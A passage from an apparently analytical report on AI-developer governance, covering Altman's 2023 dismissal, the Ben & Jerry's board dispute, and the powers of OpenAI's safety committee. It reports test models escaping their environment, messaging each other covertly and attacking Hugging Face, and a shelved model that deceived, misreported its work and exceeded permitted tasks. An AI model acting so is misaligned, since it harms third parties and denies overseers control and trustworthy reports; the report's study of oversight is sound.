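More evidence came from the spring 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning their nonprofit mission. Toner testified that the board removed Altman because of a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley likewise said that the board had real doubts about whether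 it could trust him. Murati complained that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Altman denied being dishonest. Quartz (2026) reports that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification for it.

Murati's most specific accusation concerns both honesty and safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She did not believe him. If she was right, the harm goes beyond one model, because a board that cannot trust its managers' reports cannot supervise safety, even if it has no objection to any particular product.

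Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a nonprofit law expert they had paid to testify, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

That assumption may be wrong. Sutskever's memo covered the same episode, but he admitted under oath that he had relied on Murati's account and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Murati called her concerns about Altman "completely management related."

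Personal conflict may also have contributed. In a message from that weekend, included in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over various issues.

Concern about Altman's honesty is a better-supported explanation for the directors' decision than disagreement over safety policy, though their mission made dishonesty more alarming than it would have been at an ordinary software company. As far as is publicly known, Altman had not defied any attempt by the board to stop a release. The crisis was therefore about whether the board could get the information it would need to set safety policy, rather than a deadlock over the policy itself.

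#### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Almost everyone agrees that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had hurried, given important partners no warning, and neither investigated fully nor let Altman answer their concerns. They had not expected to destabilize the company. Sutskever testified that the board rushed because it was inexperienced, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Nadella, who described the episode as "amateur city," testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors he spoke to.

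The four directors who voted to remove Altman had a reason for secrecy. Altman and Brockman held two of the six board seats, so the removal needed all four of the other votes. Sutskever, one of the four, had at one point supported removing Toner, another of them, from the board. If the directors had consulted Microsoft or senior staff, Altman might have heard about the plan and persuaded one of the four to change sides. But the secrecy also meant that nobody outside the board was ready to defend the decision.

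This does not explain why the directors said so little after Friday noon, when Altman already knew. They had a 52-page memo but gave the staff no examples from it. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees and describing an "evil coup." Employees were hearing a detailed complaint from Altman and Brockman but only a general statement from the board.

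Murati's support might have made a difference. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to make its decision look legitimate before she would stay on as interim chief executive, and did not see that her own support would help. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner was a director on the losing side and may be biased, but her view is plausible because Murati had told the board about some of the problems herself and could have explained them to her colleagues.

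Even if the board had prepared better, OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft's money and computers. Nadella publicly supported Murati and her team on the first day, so he might have accepted the dismissal if the directors had explained it to him in advance. But Microsoft was privately pressing for Altman's return, and it had billions of dollars at stake. Better preparation would have improved the board's chances, but they might still have been poor.

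#### Did the directors harm their own mission?

Fried and Reiter blame OpenAI's governance structure. They argue that the directors caused "double trouble" by nearly wiping out the investors and making the company less safe by the directors' own standards. Altman stayed, and most of the directors left. Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports had described as among the more safety-minded leaders, later started competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that any of this would have happened if people with money at risk had appointed the board. Their argument does not depend on the directors' motives, and they allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

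The directors took an enormous risk with investors' money, but the investors had agreed to back a company that put its mission first. They also suffered no lasting loss. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to Ortutay and O'Brien.

There is some evidence of harm to the mission. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones, and that OpenAI later broke up both of its long-term safety teams. But she had watched the company shift from research toward commercial products over several years, so some of this might have happened anyway. Murati's departure is weak evidence, since she had campaigned for Altman's return and stayed until late 2024. Showing that the dismissal caused the decline would require records of what OpenAI planned to do with its safety teams before November 2023.

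Fried and Reiter are probably right that investor-appointed directors would not have dismissed Altman in this way. They might not have dismissed him at all, even with good reason, because he was so valuable to the business. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on whether the accusations against him were true, which could not have been established by changing the board's structure.

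## What happened when Ben and Jerry's split control between a board and a chief executive?

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, never had the power to dismiss its chief executive, and on paper neither the chief executive nor the company's owner could dismiss them. The two sides shared control on these terms from 2000 until late 2025, which makes Ben & Jerry's the closest corporate case of separate tenures. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, could dismiss their chief executive, although they could not make the dismissal last.

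### Who appointed whom

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its stock had lost nearly half its peak value, and buyers were interested. Unilever won the deal partly by promising to protect the company's social mission. It paid $326 million, according to Legal Newsline.

Fried and Reiter describe the resulting board as having 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected one another by majority vote. Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors asked it to. Terms lasted a year, but the merger agreement did not limit how many a director could serve, according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the charitable Ben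 & Jerry's Foundation filed jointly with the former directors.

Unilever chose the chief executive. It had to consult one or two board members in good faith first but did not need their consent. The chief executive ran the business without asking Unilever or the board for approval.

Ben & Jerry's does not exactly match a presidential system, because its chief executive answered to Unilever. The conflict was between Unilever and the independent directors, with the chief executive between them. As in a presidential system, though, neither side could remove the other. The directors were also weaker than OpenAI's, who had full control of their company. Ben & Jerry's directors could obstruct Unilever, but they could not run the company themselves because they did not control its money or staff.

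The board seemed to have time on its side. The foundation's brief quotes Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, as saying that the board would never go away: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

### Decisions that belonged to both sides

The shareholders' agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand, and gave Unilever and the chief executive primary responsibility for finance, operations and everything else. The board could also block the chief executive's actions on new products, product standards, marketing content and trademark use if a majority of the board reasonably judged that an action would damage the essential integrity of the brand.

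Dividing control by subject is difficult because an important decision rarely involves only one. The table shows three decisions that the two sides later fought over, and how each side could claim them.

| Decision | Why the board could claim it | Why Unilever and its chief executive could claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a factory | The social mission covers harm to the local community | Factories are part of operations |
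| Ending a foreign license | The board guards the use of the trademark | Contracts and sales are part of operations and finance |
| Publishing a political statement | The board oversees the social mission and marketing content | The staff who publish it report to the chief executive |

Overlapping powers like these can cause deadlock even when both sides accept the rules. In the earlier example with two vetoes, each side knows the other must agree. At Ben & Jerry's, each side could read the agreement and conclude that a decision was its alone. A side that offered a compromise would then be giving up what it saw as its right, and might weaken its claim to the next decision.

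Under one clause, Unilever could not stop the board from fulfilling its obligations, but the dispute then became what those obligations were. The agreement limited the social mission to the company's "historical" one while allowing its objectives to evolve, so the limits of the mission could also change.

### Two quiet decades

The two sides settled some disputes privately. In 2008, the chief executive proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by their account Unilever backed down. According to the foundation's brief, the directors also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards against genetically modified ones. Relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

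The board had a veto and little other power. That suited the factory dispute, because the directors wanted to keep something as it was and needed only to stop the chief executive from acting. The dispute that broke the arrangement began when the directors wanted a change.

### The Israeli license

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, also ran a nonprofit, the Oakland Institute, that campaigned on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Zinger could not easily comply, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on location.

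In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would let the license expire at the end of 2022. Zinger could not renew without the company's consent, so the license would lapse by default if the two sides failed to agree, which favored the directors.

The board and the chief executive could not even agree on the announcement. The chief executive added a sentence promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement." The directors had wanted a statement without that promise, but they did not control the website, so they sent their own version to NBC News.

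At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who had urged Unilever to end the boycott, later joined Unilever's board. Fried and Reiter also point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value. The fall is weak evidence of the boycott's cost, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the news report they cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices.

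In June 2022, Unilever got around the default by permanently transferring the Israeli business to Zinger instead of renewing the license. The transfer included rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5-2 to sue, with both of Unilever's appointees against. Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal. Legal Insurrection (2022), a conservative legal blog, reported that a federal judge refused to block the deal that August.

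The two sides settled in December 2022, so no court ruled on who had the right to decide on the license. The settlement restated the board's authority and required its approval for decisions affecting the mission or the brand. It also required Unilever to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal selected, subject to Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. Unilever rejected her first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. When Unilever rejected her next choices too, the board sued again.

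### How the owner emptied the board

The second lawsuit, filed in November 2024, was also about political speech. The directors allege that Unilever blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza in December 2023 and a post planned for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the latter because it named him. Here the default favored Unilever, because a statement has no effect unless someone publishes it.

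By then the chief executive, Dave Stever, who had started at the company as a tour guide more than 30 years before, was working with the directors. According to the foundation's brief, his performance review criticized him for "repeatedly" giving in to the board, and a Unilever executive told him, "You need to fix your board." In March 2025 Unilever told the directors that it meant to replace him. They say it gave them four days to respond and announced the decision before the required advisory committee existed. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

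If the directors' account is right, Stever's departure shows why Unilever's power to appoint the chief executive mattered more than its duty to consult the board. A chief executive who sided with the board could have ended the deadlock in its favor, but only for as long as Unilever let him stay.

Unilever had already announced in 2024 that it would separate its ice cream brands into a new company. The Magnum Ice Cream Company became independent in December 2025, with Unilever keeping a 19.9% stake. Within days, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years of service, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign a new code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the board's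 eight members had left and that the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

Magnum says it did not remove anyone and only changed who was eligible to serve. The directors say this amounts to removal and argue that an owner cannot use bylaws to cancel a promise it made in a contract. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Magnum told Reuters its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement and standard corporate governance."

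On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the former directors' claims and part of an eighth (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). He acknowledged that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting its power to sue. But he found that the agreement listed all of the board's powers, and that they "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's." He allowed some claims about payments and the board's governance to proceed.

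Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its foundation. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, quotes a spokesperson who said the appointments followed the merger agreement, while Cohen argued that they were improper. Either way, the old directors had lost the right to choose their own successors, which had made their tenure separate.

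On September 4 Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive conduct and of breaching her fiduciary duties, in part by channeling about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute. Her lawyers replied that Unilever executives had once dismissed such allegations as slander, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Mittal is also suing Unilever for defamation. On October 28, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* that a California judge was unlikely to dismiss that case.

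Cohen and Greenfield want the company back. Daily Sabah's *Ben & Jerry's founders seek to regain control of brand* describes their talks with an executive at the investment firm KKR about a plan to give employees stock. Dnews' *Ben & Jerry's* reports Magnum's statement that Ben & Jerry's is not for sale.

### Did the directors defeat their own purpose?

Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk," named after this case, for the danger of "double trouble" for both investors and the mission. The directors set out to stop the sale of Ben & Jerry's in Israeli-controlled territory. Zinger previously needed the company's consent to keep selling the ice cream, but now he can sell it for as long as he likes. Fried and Reiter blame the directors' lack of accountability to investors, as they do in OpenAI's case. They add that no pay scheme could reward directors for serving such an open-ended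 mission well.

Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. This is a reason to check how the paper characterizes the directors, though it does not make the argument wrong. For example, the paper says that the company's historical mission had focused only on matters such as sustainability, charity and food ingredients, and did not extend to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. But the foundation's brief points out that the company had campaigned on Cold War military spending and the Gulf War before the sale to Unilever.

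The evidence that the directors set back their own cause over Israel is fairly strong, but they may still have gained something. Zinger did not get the English-language trademark, and the settlement secured money for human rights groups and Palestinian almond farmers, although the directors say Unilever has not paid all of it. The boycott also let the directors take a stand, which Fried and Reiter concede may have mattered more to them than succeeding.

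The directors explain the collapse differently. They say they used the powers Unilever had promised them, and that Unilever and then Magnum broke the promise once it became expensive. Both accounts could be true. The directors may have started a dispute they could not win, and the owner may have breached the contract to end it. The surviving claims could partly settle whether the owner breached the contract, but no court will decide whether the boycott was wise.

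Van den Hoek (2025), a New York University law student, takes a more favorable view of the structure in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*. She concludes that the makeup of the board was "surprisingly resilient" and protected the mission far better than contractual commitments about how the company would behave. Her view has some support. Unilever could block a post or withhold a payment while the directors were still in place, but they kept objecting and suing until Magnum got rid of them.

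However, van den Hoek wrote before December 2025, when a new parent company tested the rules on who sat on the board. Those rules were themselves terms of a contract, and they failed. Her other main conclusion has held up better. She argued that by selling the company in 2000, its founders gave up the ownership that would have let them protect its mission.

Ben & Jerry's has continued some of its activism since the directors left. A spokesperson told Food Processing, in *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), that the company had recently criticized the Trump administration over mail-in voting and promoted a flavor with the slogan "Fudge Fascism." Cohen, however, says the brand has shied away from criticizing the administration. The company's activism may now depend on what Magnum will tolerate.

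### From ice cream to AI safety

The lesson about overlapping authority probably applies more strongly to AI developers than to Ben & Jerry's, because most decisions about ice cream have little to do with social justice. Releasing a new model is usually both the biggest commercial decision and the biggest safety decision a developer makes. Choosing how much computing power to spend on testing also involves both commerce and safety. If a charter gave "safety" to one body and "operations" to another, both could claim authority over nearly every important decision.

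What happened to the directors is a weaker guide to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no parent company like Unilever. Unilever was huge, and it could transfer a subsidiary's foreign business and later separate itself from the whole brand. The safety boards at OpenAI and Anthropic also have a narrower purpose than social justice, and investors partly share it because a catastrophe would ruin them too. Fried and Reiter would answer that benefiting humanity is just as open-ended as social justice. But they have only two examples of guardians whom investors could not dismiss, and one of those avoided open conflict for two decades.

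The consequences of delay also differ. Keeping the Waterbury factory open for another year while the two sides argued might have cost Unilever some money. If an AI developer's leaders argue for a year over safeguards on a model already in use, the public bears the risk.

Castel's ruling matters for any company that divides power by contract. The directors had a written veto, but they could not sue in the company's name to enforce it, and the staff who would have had to obey it worked for the other side. A safety board that can forbid a release would need to know, before any dispute, whether it could go to court if the chief executive released the model anyway.

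## Can OpenAI's safety committee stop its chief executive today?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the legal power to halt the release of a model, and Sam Altman cannot overrule it on his own. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee has formally asked for delays at least twice, but it is not known to have insisted on one against the chief executive's wishes. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of the company that the committee oversees.

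### What two attorneys general secured

State attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so before restructuring it needed to know that the attorneys general of those states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, would not object. Under its December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have run charitable projects without controlling the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of OpenAI who had opposed that plan, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the two officials won 20 concessions before they let a different version go ahead in October 2025.

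Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's Class N stock gives it the sole power to appoint the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and also lets it remove them.

An unusual clause in the company's charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security issues, without the balancing of interests usually required of a public benefit corporation's directors. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. On these issues, directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests.

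The clause rules out profit as a reason to release a risky model, but it does not make safety the mission. A director could argue in good faith that an early release serves humanity by spreading a useful technology or keeping a less careful rival from taking the lead.

The agreement also promises the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, through a contract between the company and the Foundation. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, and a group of OpenAI staff judges whether a model has crossed one. Without the power to go beyond the thresholds, the committee could do little more than check that managers had followed their own rules.

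It is unclear how far these powers reach. In September 2024 the nonprofit's board adopted a document defining the committee's authority, but neither that document nor the contract is public. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has never explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision, and asks whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Ben & Jerry's had similar trouble over the meaning of "social mission". If managers can classify a decision as purely commercial, the committee may never see it.

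### How a dispute would run

Suppose Altman wants to release a model, and the committee thinks it would make breaking into computer networks too easy. The committee can ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards or forbid the release. If the approval right works as the agreement describes, the model stays unreleased until the committee agrees. The contract might weaken this rule, for example by treating silence after a set period as approval, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

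Altman could accept the delay, offer new evidence, appeal to the Foundation's board or order the release anyway. The table shows each side's main moves and what limits them.

| Move | Who can make it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay or halt a release | The SSC | It has to learn about the danger in time |
| Change the SSC's members | The Foundation's board | The chair cannot sit on the company's board |
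| Reduce the SSC's authority | The Foundation's board | Its promises to both attorneys general, and advance notice to California |
| Release the model anyway | Altman and his managers | The company would break its contract with the Foundation |
| Dismiss Altman | The company's board | Staff and investors may resist, as in 2023 |
| Replace the company's directors | The Foundation's board, at any time | Most of its members would be voting on their own seats or those of close colleagues |
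| Go to court | The Foundation or an attorney general | A lawsuit may take longer than a release |

The Foundation is a separate corporation and a party to the contract, so it should be able to sue in its own name, unlike the former directors of Ben & Jerry's, who had no right to sue on their company's behalf. But the SSC is only a committee of the Foundation's board and would probably need the full board's support to go to court.

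The full board could also undercut the committee by replacing its members. Taking away the committee's power to halt releases would be harder, since OpenAI promised California that the committee would keep it. The agreement leaves open whether the board may reverse an individual committee decision.

Stockholders have a weaker power. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote can remove directors of the company, but no more than a third of them in any 12 months, and only the Foundation can appoint replacements. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation used its 26% stake to oppose a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it, so Microsoft could block it by not voting for it. Not For Private Gain still objects to this power because investors could use it against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission.

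California's attorney general can enforce the state's agreement with OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, for instance if OpenAI stripped the committee of its authority. The attorneys general of both states can also act against the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that such neglect would, in principle, include a committee allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

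Nobody has to tell the attorneys general about a dispute over a particular model. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission or a serious cut in its Class N rights. For other matters, the attorney general relies mostly on quarterly meetings with senior managers and twice-yearly meetings with Foundation directors. A company can release a model between two meetings, so the attorneys general are better placed to protect OpenAI's governance structure than to settle a dispute within it.

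This arrangement is unlikely to produce deadlock. Altman has no legal right to block a stricter safeguard that the committee requires, so he and the committee cannot each veto the other. If neither gave way, the Foundation's board could settle the dispute by a majority vote, since it has authority over both.

A halt would probably be easier to sustain than Altman's dismissal was in 2023. The company would not need a new chief executive, and employees who would quit over the loss of one might accept a delayed product. A long halt on an important model could still become a fight over whether Altman stayed.

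### The same people on both boards

The Foundation's power over the company depends on its directors' willingness to use it, and most of them would be using it against the company's board, on which they also sit. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman is a member of both. Only Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, serve on the Foundation's board alone. They can attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

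Replacing the company's directors would presumably take six of the Foundation's 11 votes. Even if Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, both voted for it, they would need four of the nine directors who sit on both boards. In October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors and Kolter was the only one not on the company's board, so he would have needed four of the other seven to reach a majority of five. Adding a second Foundation-only director has therefore not reduced the number of dual directors whose votes are needed, though there are now more of them to recruit from.

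OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards learn about the company's plans early, and two boards with nearly the same members are unlikely to spend a year blocking each other. Ben & Jerry's might have avoided much of its trouble if the same people had been responsible for both the brand's mission and its finances.

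But that benefit comes from giving up separation. The same person must consider only the mission on safety questions, then weigh stockholders' returns when the next agenda item is a sales target. Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious directors would find this hard to do consistently, and that if they were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors would mean nothing. OpenAI must give dual directors annual training on their duties, but one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer.

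Altman would have a conflict of interest if the Foundation's board discussed a dispute between him and the SSC. He left the committee in 2024, and he has only one of 11 votes on the board. The California agreement has no clause that specifically bars him from voting on such a dispute. It requires conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI has not published their details.

Other directors have commercial reasons to want OpenAI to do well. Not For Private Gain found that, before Christiano joined, six of the Foundation's ten directors had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, run financial companies that buy OpenAI's services. The OpenAI Foundation said they had experience leading through technological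 and market change. Being a customer does not necessarily make a director dependent on Altman, and a bank could find another supplier. However, the company's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

The Foundation has money at stake too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, puts the Foundation's holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That figure includes rights to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A long halt could cost the Foundation money it wants to spend on curing diseases. The mission-only clause bars the company's directors from weighing stockholders' profits in a safety decision, but they might reasonably see the Foundation's charitable work as part of the mission.

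Critics doubted the Foundation's independence from the start. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked what would protect that independence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim is too strong, since the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in 2023. But the dismissal failed and most of those directors were replaced, which gives today's directors a reason to avoid a confrontation.

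### What the committee has done so far

The SSC had almost no public record for at least its first year. In November 2025, Kolter said the committee could request delays until the company met certain conditions (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter said more under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" on two occasions. On many others, he said, its requests for information or more data before a final review had also delayed a model. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

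This is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers send it. How much more is unclear because the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback might mean that Altman accepts the committee's authority, that managers already had doubts about the models, or that the delays were short. Managers who would accept a week's delay to finish some tests might still resist a delay of six months.

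#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The important question for the SSC is who knew what beforehand. Staff had noticed in May that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were behind the attack.

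As of September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. If nobody had, the committee's power to halt releases was of little use, because the danger came from models OpenAI had not yet tried to release. The committee also has authority over development. But managers have an obvious occasion to ask for approval when they release a model, while directors learn of an odd pattern in a test log only if a staff member decides it matters.

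Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause, partly because of this incident. That rating goes further than the evidence, because the incident shows that safeguards and monitoring failed but not that any director put stockholders' interests ahead of the mission. Showing that would take board minutes, or testimony about why staff let the evaluations continue. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreement, notes that the California attorney general's office is investigating.

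OpenAI gave the SSC oversight of the company's investigation into the incident. It also paused some work on its next models, and wrote in August that "a significant number of workloads" would stay paused until they met stricter security rules. A company essay published in late November described a September pause as a real competitive setback, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI adds that it often has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

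Six weeks after disclosing the incident, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse before the launch.

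Not For Private Gain had criticized OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, shortly beforehand for setting out no safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI had promised to revise it. If the SSC's approval right works as the agreement describes, the committee must have accepted this launch, possibly without a settled written standard to judge it by.

#### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

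On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

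The public evidence suggests that management made the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, although it looks like the kind of decision the SSC exists to make. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the decision to the company and mentions no order from the committee. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at the company Altman runs, explained the decision. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done.

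The committee may still have influenced the decision. Managers might have consulted it, or dropped the model because they expected it to refuse approval. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so its involvement would leave no public record. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution that autumn, including the attention its earlier incidents had drawn. Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development.

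OpenAI's managers deserve credit for giving up a planned product on safety grounds. There is no sign that Altman wanted to launch it, so the decision is weak evidence of whether the SSC could have stopped the launch if he had.

### What has changed since September 2026

#### A second separate director

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to have a second director serving only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Christiano's appointment on September 9 fulfilled that promise seven weeks early. He also joined the SSC, which had four members in late 2025. If nobody has left since, three of its five members still sit on the company's board.

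Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

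OpenAI's critics see Christiano's appointment to the committee as the least the company could do. *OpenAI Report Card* calls it closer to a public relations move than proactive governance, because it came during an uproar over safety. The OpenAI Foundation argues that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance. Both could be right, since a company under pressure may appoint a real critic to reassure the public. Christiano cannot outvote the rest of the committee, but he can recognize a weak safety test, and OpenAI would find it hard to play down his resignation.

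Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. This could cause confusion, but it almost certainly refers to his government job, because a similar rule at OpenAI would leave him with nothing to do on the committee. He can apparently still help the SSC with evaluations.

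#### Staff and reporting

The SSC's members are part-time directors, so they need staff to read test results, question engineers and notice what is missing. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive. It has since hired more people, but its announced hires have mostly worked on grants and general operations.

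The California agreement should make this easy to fix. It requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board makes the final decision. The committee could presumably have its own analysts if the board insisted.

Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial suggests that the board may see its role differently. He described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny its duty to supervise. A supervisor needs people who can tell when a laboratory's account is incomplete and who do not owe their jobs to the managers they are checking, but it does not need a research laboratory of its own.

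OpenAI also promised to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first year ended in late October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to explain when the SSC has delayed releases, what staff it has and what managers told it before the Hugging Face attack. The agreement does not require these details, so OpenAI could publish a report on time every year without disclosing how the committee uses its powers.

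#### Going public

OpenAI filed for a public offering in June 2026 and now plans to sell shares in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A funding round this autumn valued it at $1.25 trillion. Once its shares trade publicly, an order to halt a major release could erase billions of dollars in market value within hours, and the directors who serve on both boards would face many more angry stockholders.

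The offering would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of stock that can vote on directors, or to change its charter in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive the offering.

The Foundation could also give up its Class N stock voluntarily, a choice the agreement leaves to its board. California would probably get 21 days' notice, because giving up the stock would amount to a change of control. The state could use that time to prepare a lawsuit, but it could not veto the decision.

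## Can Anthropic's trust prevail over its chief executive?

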